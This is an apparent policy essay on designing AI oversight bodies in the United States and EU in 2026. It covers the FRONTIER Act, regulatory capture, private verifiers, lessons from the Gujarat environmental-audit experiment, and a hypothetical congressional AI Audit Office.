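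Neither institute can demand to see a model. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily. The companies have good reasons to cooperate, since government testers know things about weapons and cyberattacks that the companies don't. But an institute that publishes an embarrassing result may get less access to the next model, and no court will order the developer to restore it. This gives developers some influence over the institutes even without lobbying.

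The EU's AI Office is much stronger on paper. The AI Act gives the powers to the Commission, which uses them through the Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, require a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of AI developers, and they can formally alert the Office if they suspect that a model endangers the EU as a whole. The Commission then decides whether to act.

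The same Commission negotiates tariffs with Washington, so it could go easy on an American developer to secure a trade deal. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, has proposed a separate enforcement authority, which would have no trade deal to protect. But elected politicians would have less control over it. The European Parliament can at least dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

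The AI Act also relies on national regulators. It requires governments to let them work impartially and to give them adequate resources, but it doesn't set a budget or a term of office. A small authority can be formally independent but have too few staff to examine anything. Poland has scaled back the AI regulator it had planned.

### Three state laws

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. New York's law is similar and also creates a permanent office to administer it.

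In California and Illinois, the attorney general enforces the law and is elected separately from the governor, so a governor who wants to protect a developer can't dismiss the person who would sue it. Developers can still donate to attorneys general, and both states' legislatures can repeal these laws like any other. Congress is the more immediate threat, because it could override all three laws with one statute.

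### Capture by developers

An industry can influence its overseers long before anyone writes a statute. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier research and media reports to classify 27 mechanisms of such influence into five categories. They tested the scheme on 25 articles, then applied it to 75 Reuters articles, and found 249 instances across all 100.

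The most common categories were influence over public debate and research, and "elusion of law", which covers breaches and contentious readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires lighter regulation. One cited example of the revolving door is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser and shareholder at the AI company Mistral.

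The count is based on reports by Reuters and other outlets, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their definition is also broad. A company that infringes copyright may have no control over the body that enforces copyright law. But the emphasis on public debate is useful, because conflict-of-interest rules do nothing about a regulator who has honestly come to believe the industry's account of what is feasible.

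### Capture by government

The federal government's dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows the opposite danger. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under laws written mainly to keep out suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit for sabotage.

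The department argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a company able to alter or disable its model might do so during an operation. Anthropic sued, calling the designation retaliation for its public stance on AI safety. In March a federal judge in San Francisco found that Anthropic would probably win and blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the challenge to it.

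The government's first argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier but a poor reason for the designation, which was meant to keep military contractors, too, from using Claude in their work for the department. The second argument is more serious, but it would apply to any supplier that updates its own software.

No AI regulator took part in any of this. The government used procurement law because it had no statute that let it restrict a developer directly. If Congress creates a regulator with that power and the president controls it, a future government could pressure an uncooperative developer in the name of safety.

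### The June draft: everything expires together

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both would create independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers' safety practices.

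| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Official who licenses verifiers | Director of CAISI, appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No budget; fees cover only the cost of registering developers |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
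| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | The Commerce Secretary |
| State laws it would override | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Obligations on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| What expires after three years | CAISI, the transparency and verification rules, and the override of state law | Nothing |

The June draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis for only three years. The audits, the duty to publish safety plans and the ban on state laws would have ended on the same date. Whistleblower protection had no end date, but it covered only people who report violations of federal AI law, much of which would have lapsed.

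Developers would have had a year to publish their plans and hire a verifier. If the draft had become law in January 2027, the audits would therefore have run for only about two years before the deadline in January 2030. If Congress had done nothing by then, the states could have enforced their own laws again.

This bargain is less fair than it looks, because the ban on state laws and the audits had separate sunset clauses. A majority in Congress friendly to the industry could have renewed the ban that developers wanted and let the audits sought by safety advocates lapse.

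Another clause could have weakened enforcement from the start. It barred any government from regulating an activity on the basis of information about it that a company had given CAISI. This makes sense for voluntary testing, because companies will share more if the information can't be used against them. But the draft also required CAISI to collect the verifiers' reports and refer violations to the attorney general. Read literally, the prohibition might have covered those reports too.

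### The FRONTIER Act: who licenses the verifiers

The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the licensing work to a new under secretary, whose office it creates in a single line of the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with the other under secretaries of commerce, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The essay also criticises the bill for giving the office no budget and no special power to hire technical experts, although it would have to write its main regulations within 180 days.

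The bill sets no term for the under secretary and no limit on dismissal, so the Commerce Secretary could replace the under secretary at any time. After the Supreme Court's ruling against Slaughter, courts might have struck down such a limit anyway.

House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a major customer of the chipmaker, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in that case. Nobody has shown that the holdings influenced him, but the bill would let whoever holds his post choose the main AI regulator.

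The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that plan. Only the very large developers in the table must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The under secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a captured official could release companies from the rules, but an official worried about the risks could not extend the rules to more companies.

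A verifier would depend on two parties. The developer chooses it, and the under secretary can take away its licence. The bill does protect verifiers in some ways:

- It must report at least every six months, and its report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
- The developer must give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
- It must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.
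- The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

The FRONTIER Act bans financial ties between a developer and its yearly auditor, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. But it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers, who are more important, to the under secretary. The Act also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. Few firms might take on the work without some protection, but under this rule a careless verifier would mainly have to fear losing its licence, and the official who decides whether to revoke it may have been captured.

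### Suspending a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop a company from developing, releasing or even internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
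2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the department itself holds, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can't issue another one on the same facts.
4. While the provisional order is in force, the secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs written findings and lasts 90 days.
5. The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.

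Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the company claimed a violation of the Constitution. So a developer could lose the use of its main product for up to 45 days on the decision of one cabinet member. The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need their agreement. Anyone who deliberately violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

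These orders expire much faster than an American national emergency, but in both cases whoever uses the power also renews it. Requiring a new written finding for renewal makes the bill stricter, because a federal court can set aside a renewal that is arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill defines the danger loosely. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending", but the bill doesn't clearly require the harm itself to be close. A secretary could use that flexibility to act early against a real threat or to punish a company.

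The sponsors tried to limit the government too. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a company could sue over any other attempt. This would not have helped Anthropic against the supply-chain designation, because the Defense Department gave different reasons. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so verifiers would have little basis for reviewing how the government itself uses these models.

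### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. It doesn't specify whether "new" obligations are those created after the bill passes or any that go beyond federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, which suggests the latter meaning. The ban would be permanent, unlike the one in the June draft.

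State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules. They could request incident reports and the verifiers' findings, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file its own suit to delay a state's, then settle for a small sum.

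### Charters and promises

In October Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed a licensing system modelled on the supervision of national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies and manage federal testing. High-risk systems would need approval before release, federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, and states could adopt stricter rules.

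Companies would need a new approval every ten years, so the expiry date would apply to the company rather than its regulator. A developer could no longer win by blocking legislation. But Congress would decide whether individual companies may exist, and each company would have a strong reason to donate to campaigns as its date approached. Rebecca Kysar described the same pattern with expiring American tax breaks. Legislators could also demand unrelated concessions, as the Texas lieutenant governor did when the Medical Board was about to expire.

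The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits companies to much less. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. Two weeks earlier he had called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company could break its promise by dismissing a critical auditor without breaking the law.

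### After the November elections

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The sponsors had split the June draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bills it received, but that none had reached the full House by mid-September. One bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (House Science Committee, 2026). Jayapal's proposal was still a framework and not a bill.

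Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. By mid-November the Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the Democrats had just won both houses, which gave Trahan less reason to compromise. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

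That change would turn the federal rules from a maximum into a minimum that states could exceed. Developers would lose the single national standard, which is what they most want from the bill, and much of their reason to support federal legislation.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. They would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump.

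Some other proposals would give power to different officials or agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public.

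State governments may move faster. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and five attorney general's offices, including those in Texas and Georgia. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress overrides it first.

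## Which devices could protect an AI oversight body

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary dismiss the official who licenses AI verifiers. Since the ruling against Slaughter, Congress can't protect a federal AI regulator from removal. Lawyers and companies have proposed other designs, and the ruling suggests another.

| Design | Who can dismiss its leaders | Who pays | What it can do | Main weakness |
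|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | The president, directly or through a secretary | Congress, or a levy | Make rules, fine companies, suspend models | The president can misuse it or switch it off |
| Licensed private verifiers | Their owners; the government can withdraw a licence | Usually the developers they assess | Inspect and report | Developers can choose lenient verifiers |
| Industry body under a regulator | Its own board | The industry, through a compulsory charge | Write rules, test models, impose lighter penalties | Developers sit on the board, and the president controls the regulator |
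| Auditor answering to Congress | Congress, for stated causes | Congress | Inspect and report | It cannot order anything |

### An agency the president controls

An executive agency is the only one of the four that can stop a dangerous model on its own authority, but it is also easy to misuse. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes an example. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using them. In practice, Anthropic had to shut the models off for everybody. According to Anthropic, the order included no explanation of the security concern.

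The government had reason to worry about models that can help hackers, but it had published no standard that Anthropic could have met, and outsiders could not judge whether the danger was real. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and both restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

A guaranteed budget does not protect an agency from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress doesn't vote on its budget every year. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment.

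### The case for private verifiers

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, wants private organisations to do much of the routine testing. The usual arguments for this are that federal agencies take years to write rules and cannot match AI companies' salaries. He thinks the events of 2026 added another argument, which is that private auditors are better insulated from politics. A president can't dismiss the head of a private auditor. The government would influence auditors mainly when it granted or reviewed their licences, and a long licence with a formal procedure for withdrawing it would reduce that influence further.

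Private auditors could also have told the public in June whether the government's concern was plausible. Wilf-Townsend adds that insulation would help more than just developers, because a president might one day want to favour a national champion, and an auditor with a long licence would find it easier to report that company's failings.

He doesn't want auditors to be fully independent, because elected officials should answer for decisions about such an important industry. He also concedes that a badly designed private scheme could be worse than a good government agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high grades to bad securities whose issuers were paying them.

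Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that the independence of agencies was always partly an illusion, because presidents could reward and punish commissioners without dismissing them. He wants governments to "insulate the facts instead". CAISI and competing private verifiers would measure what models can do, and politicians would decide how to respond. Freedman has an interest in this outcome, since he runs Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the private verification approach and promotes it to lawmakers.

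One advantage of Freedman's plan is that Congress and the states could act on the verifiers' findings even if the White House ignored them. But measurement and politics are harder to separate than he suggests. In a press release, Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act for setting a single standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". A verifier can't decide whether mitigation is adequate without deciding how much danger is acceptable, and Freedman wants to leave that kind of choice to politicians. The head of CAISI would also still answer to the Commerce Secretary, so the president could influence the government's half of the measurement.

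Freedman expects verifiers to earn credibility through competition, and Fathom wants the government to revoke the licences of those whose work proves unreliable in practice. This works well for products that fail often, but catastrophes are rare. A careless verifier could look as good as a careful one for years, and developers would have a strong incentive to choose the cheaper, more lenient one.

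Accountability is also weak. If a verifier approved a model that later caused a disaster, the government could blame the verifier, and the verifier could say it had applied the government's standard. Voters can't dismiss a private company, and the FRONTIER Act would bar most lawsuits against it.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on auditor shopping comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required many polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. Auditors can lose their certificates for false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some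 auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

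1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

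Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the honesty of the two kinds of audit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit when colleges repeated them | 19% | 14% |

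Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, but repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. The new system eliminated most, but not all, of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new one, so the improvement was not simply a result of honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

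Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues argue that plants cut pollution where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of violations where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

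The size of the pollution effect is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of the effect comes from a few very dirty plants in the old system, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The experiment also tested all the changes together, so we can't tell which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers had not introduced it at random. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the colleges checking them to start colluding.

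### What carries over to AI audits

AI developers have the same motive as the factories to favor lenient auditors. Illinois lets developers pay their own auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would let them choose their verifiers. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them centrally would prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient verifier with more work, and neither measure requires new science.

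Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI. Two laboratories can measure the same chemical in the same outlet pipe and expect similar numbers. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. Companies also change their models between tests, so two verifiers could disagree without either being careless. Paying verifiers to agree could even teach them to copy one another.

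Planted faults might work better. Duflo and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman, who proposed that whoever hires an inspector should sometimes secretly change what the inspector checks and see whether the inspector reports the change. An oversight body could give a verifier a model with a hidden flaw and see whether the verifier finds it. This would test the verifier's diligence, but not its ability to find a danger nobody had thought of.

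In Gujarat, 34 firms took part in the second year, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few organisations can test them. With three verifiers and five developers, everyone would soon know everyone else, and even under a lottery, a tester might go easy on a company that could offer a job later. It may also take months to learn how a developer works, so assignments would have to last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors.

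The regulator in Gujarat was willing to punish the worst polluters. If an American agency ignored accurate reports about AI models, the reports might not make the models any safer.

### An industry body with a supervisor

Google prefers a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Under Google's proposal, as described by Nguyen and colleagues, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required to release a model in the United States.

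Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version in July 2026. A week later Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported growing support. By then the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA that April and has since worked out the details. Congress could in theory let a federal agency pay engineers $1 million a year and skip the usual rule-making delays, but he argues that in practice Congress grants such freedoms only to supervised industry bodies. Developers would also have a reason to write rules quickly, because the supervisor could impose its own if they missed a deadline.

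FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas also wants independent members to outnumber industry members by two or three. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new independent member would need the support of a majority of each group, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

That double approval gives developers too much power. On a board of FINRA's size, five of the ten industry members could block any independent candidate they thought too strict. They could also benefit from vacancies, because if three of the twelve independent seats were empty, the ten industry members would outnumber the nine remaining independents. A hostile supervisor could produce the same result with its veto.

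Courts also don't let private bodies make binding rules unless a government agency keeps control. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a scheme for a private horse-racing authority because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power six weeks later. Courts still disagree about how much enforcement such a body may do by itself. The president can now dismiss the leaders of the supervising agency, so the control that the law requires makes the private body less independent.

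Thomas proposes limits on the supervisor's power to edit rules, and says the president could not remove the board's members because they would not be government officials. The claim about removal is less secure than he suggests. Congress created a private nonprofit corporation to oversee company auditors, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its board members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from removal. The SEC appointed those members, whereas Thomas would give the supervisor only a veto over appointments. But Congress might name the first independent members of Thomas's board, and the board's rules would have the force of law.

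Nguyen and his co-authors, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, worry more about funding and access. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. They would keep industry money out of setting safety standards but let companies pay for shared testing equipment. At present a developer decides for each release whether outsiders may test the model. Nguyen and his co-authors would put funding and access, including access to unreleased models, into one agreement lasting several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

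They leave open who would pay for the standards instead. Congress can cut a yearly budget, and a foundation can stop its grants. Thomas would charge companies that sell computing power a percentage within limits set by the statute. Some of the largest sellers, such as Google, also develop models, so this funding wouldn't be neutral. But a company that must pay regardless of what the body reports has much less influence over it than a client who can leave.

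### An auditor that answers to Congress

In its ruling against Slaughter, the Supreme Court left room for protected bodies that only investigate and report to Congress. An AI auditor modelled on the Government Accountability Office (GAO) might qualify if it tested AI models for Congress. This is an inference from the ruling, and nobody quoted above proposes such an auditor.

The US Government Accountability Office has a good record of independence to build on. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. The president nominates someone after a commission of congressional leaders suggests candidates, and the Senate confirms the choice. Congress can dismiss the comptroller general for stated causes by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

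In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive work to someone it can dismiss. Under a 1985 deficit-reduction law, if the deficit was too large, the comptroller general calculated the necessary spending cuts and the president had to order them without changes. The Court struck this down by seven votes to two because Congress could dismiss the comptroller general, who was doing executive work by deciding how to carry out the law.

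An AI auditor could pass or fail this test depending on what happens to its report:

- If it tells Congress that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, it is probably safe, because it is only informing legislators.
- If developers need its approval before they release a model, it is applying the law to private companies and would almost certainly fail.
- If the Commerce Secretary must suspend every model that it rates as dangerous, it would probably fail too, because the secretary would be in the same position as the president under the 1985 law.
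- If the secretary must answer its report in writing but may disagree, it would probably pass.

Congress couldn't protect an auditor with binding powers by giving up its own right to dismiss the auditor, because the office would then be exercising executive power and the president could dismiss its head at will.

Even inspection carries some legal risk. The GAO mostly audits federal programmes, and an office that permanently inspected private companies would be new. The justices counted investigating businesses for violations as part of the FTC's executive work. An AI auditor would be safer if it studied dangers on Congress's behalf and left violations to prosecutors.

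It would also depend on Congress for money. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half. Congress did not adopt the cut, but any auditor whose reports embarrass a majority could face a similar threat.

### Which devices suit fast technical change

A device can protect people, procedures or technical rules. Protecting technical rules is the most dangerous of the three for AI oversight, because they go out of date so quickly. The bills and proposals define a frontier model partly by the computing used to train it, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Thomas calls this an imprecise measure and wants the supervisor to replace it later with a test of capabilities. If a constitution fixed the threshold, developers could build dangerous models just below it for decades.

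| Device | A sensible use in AI oversight | A poor use | What the useful version needs in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on hostile participants | Excluding people with financial ties to developers | Excluding a company for its political views | Statute |
| Unamendable clause | Guaranteeing that some independent inspection exists | Fixing a threshold or testing method | A new or amended constitution |
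| Supermajority | Making it hard for a board to hide a report | Approving every new test | Statute for a board; constitution to bind Congress |
| Staggered, protected terms | Letting members update tests without fearing dismissal | Protecting a board that nobody reviews | Statute for an auditor; constitution for a regulator with executive power |
| Sunset clause | Ending emergency orders and old thresholds | Ending the oversight body itself | Statute |
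| Veto | Suspending one dangerous release for a short time | Requiring several bodies to approve each update | Statute, with the executive making the decision |

A treaty could give an AI oversight body some of the protection a constitution would. The EU's treaties protect the European Central Bank's independence, and they can be changed only if every member state agrees. The EU's AI Office has no such protection. A treaty could also create international inspectors whom no single government appoints. That would help little if the United States left, and US presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

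Google suggests a weaker arrangement, in which countries would test their own companies and accept each other's results. It would be quicker to set up, but each country would rely on institutions that another government might have captured.

### A hypothetical AI Audit Office

The best combination for the United States may be a congressional auditor that uses the methods tested in Gujarat. Suppose Congress created an AI Audit Office on these terms:

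- **Members.** Seven people serve one seven-year term each, and one seat opens every year. The leaders of the two main parties in the House and the Senate fill one seat each, and the National Academy of Sciences fills the other three. The seats open in alternation, starting and ending with a party leader's seat.
- **Vacancies.** A member stays until a successor arrives. If a party leader hasn't filled a seat within 90 days, the other party's leader in the same house may do so.
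- **Removal.** Five of the other six members can dismiss a member for misconduct or incapacity, after a hearing.
- **Money.** Companies that sell AI computing in the United States pay 0.1 per cent of those sales. The total must be between $150 million and $300 million a year, and the office keeps a year's spending in reserve at a Federal Reserve bank.
- **Access.** Developers must hand over any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at least 30 days before they release it or start using it internally. The Commerce Secretary can add other models but cannot exempt any.
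- **Verifiers.** The office assigns private verifiers by lottery for three years and pays them a flat fee. University laboratories repeat one test in five, and some tests contain planted faults.
- **Reports.** Congress receives each full report at once. A summary without dangerous details becomes public after 60 days unless five members vote to delay it, for at most 90 days. The Commerce Secretary must reply in writing.
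- **Review.** The GAO reviews the office every five years. If Congress passes no new law, the office continues.

If computing companies sold $200 billion a year, the charge would raise $200 million. Eighty engineers at $1 million each would cost $80 million. Verifiers for eight developers might cost $64 million, and repeating a fifth of their tests might cost another $13 million. That would leave $43 million for secure facilities and other staff.

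The office could not fine anyone or block a release. It could ask a court to enforce its demands for access, as congressional committees do, and state attorneys general could sue companies under state law.

### A hostile president

This law gives the president no power to dismiss the seven members. He might dismiss them anyway, claiming that they exercise executive power. They would have a much better defence than Slaughter had, because they could not give orders to anybody. But they might be out of office for a year or more while the courts decided.

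He has easier ways to weaken the office. The executive controls security clearances, and without them the staff could not use classified knowledge of weapons in their tests. The Treasury could withhold the money it collects for the office, which would do serious harm once the year's reserve ran out. The Commerce Secretary could answer every report with one sentence.

When Lutnick issued his order in June 2026, the office would already have spent 30 days testing Anthropic's models, and it could have told Congress whether the weakness that worried him was new or serious. A reader who replied to Freedman asked what would make an administration honour a measurement it disliked, and the office would not solve that problem. The order would still have taken effect, although Lutnick would have found it harder to defend if the tests had shown no serious danger.

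### A majority backed by developers

Suppose developers spend heavily on a future election, and their allies win the presidency, the House and 53 Senate seats. An ordinary law to abolish the office would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, seven more than they have. But changes to taxes and spending can pass with a simple majority under a special budget procedure. In 2025 Congress used that procedure to cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's maximum funding almost by half. The new majority could use it to reduce the charge on computing to almost nothing, and the office would run out of money about a year later.

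No statute can prevent this. The office's best protection would be the groups that use its reports, such as insurers, foreign governments and state prosecutors, but they might not care enough to win the vote.

Taking over the board would be slower. The majority party's leaders fill only two of the seven seats. Developers who won over the leaders of both parties could fill four, but those seats would take six or seven years to open.

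### A Congress that passes nothing

Deadlock does the least damage to the office. Without a new bill, the office continues after its five-year review and keeps its funding, and its staff can change their tests without anyone's approval. Opponents therefore gain nothing by blocking a bill, whereas Texas politicians could close a regulator by withholding its renewal. A party leader who refuses to fill a seat risks losing it to the other party.

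The definition of a covered model would still become outdated. Developers may learn to build dangerous models with far less computing power, and the office would have no right to see those models unless the Commerce Secretary extended the definition to them. A secretary who sided with developers could decline to do so. Congress could reduce this problem in the original law by also covering any model that matches the capabilities of one the office has already tested, although companies would then argue about what counts as a match.

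### A captured office

Suppose four of the seven members want to please developers. They could choose easy tests, write mild summaries and hire weak verifiers for the lottery. They couldn't suppress a report, because that takes five votes and the committees in Congress would already have it. The university laboratories might notice if verifiers kept missing planted faults, but the four could also choose friendlier laboratories. The GAO should therefore select the laboratories and publish how often their results differ from the verifiers'.

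If the people who appoint members are honest, the office can recover within one to four years. One new member is enough if a captured member's term ends first, but the three honest members' terms may all end before that. Meanwhile, the office could give a dangerous model a favourable report, which the developer would quote in court and in advertisements. The law that creates the office should therefore leave state audits in force. Illinois could then still require a developer to hire another auditor, although the developer would choose that auditor.
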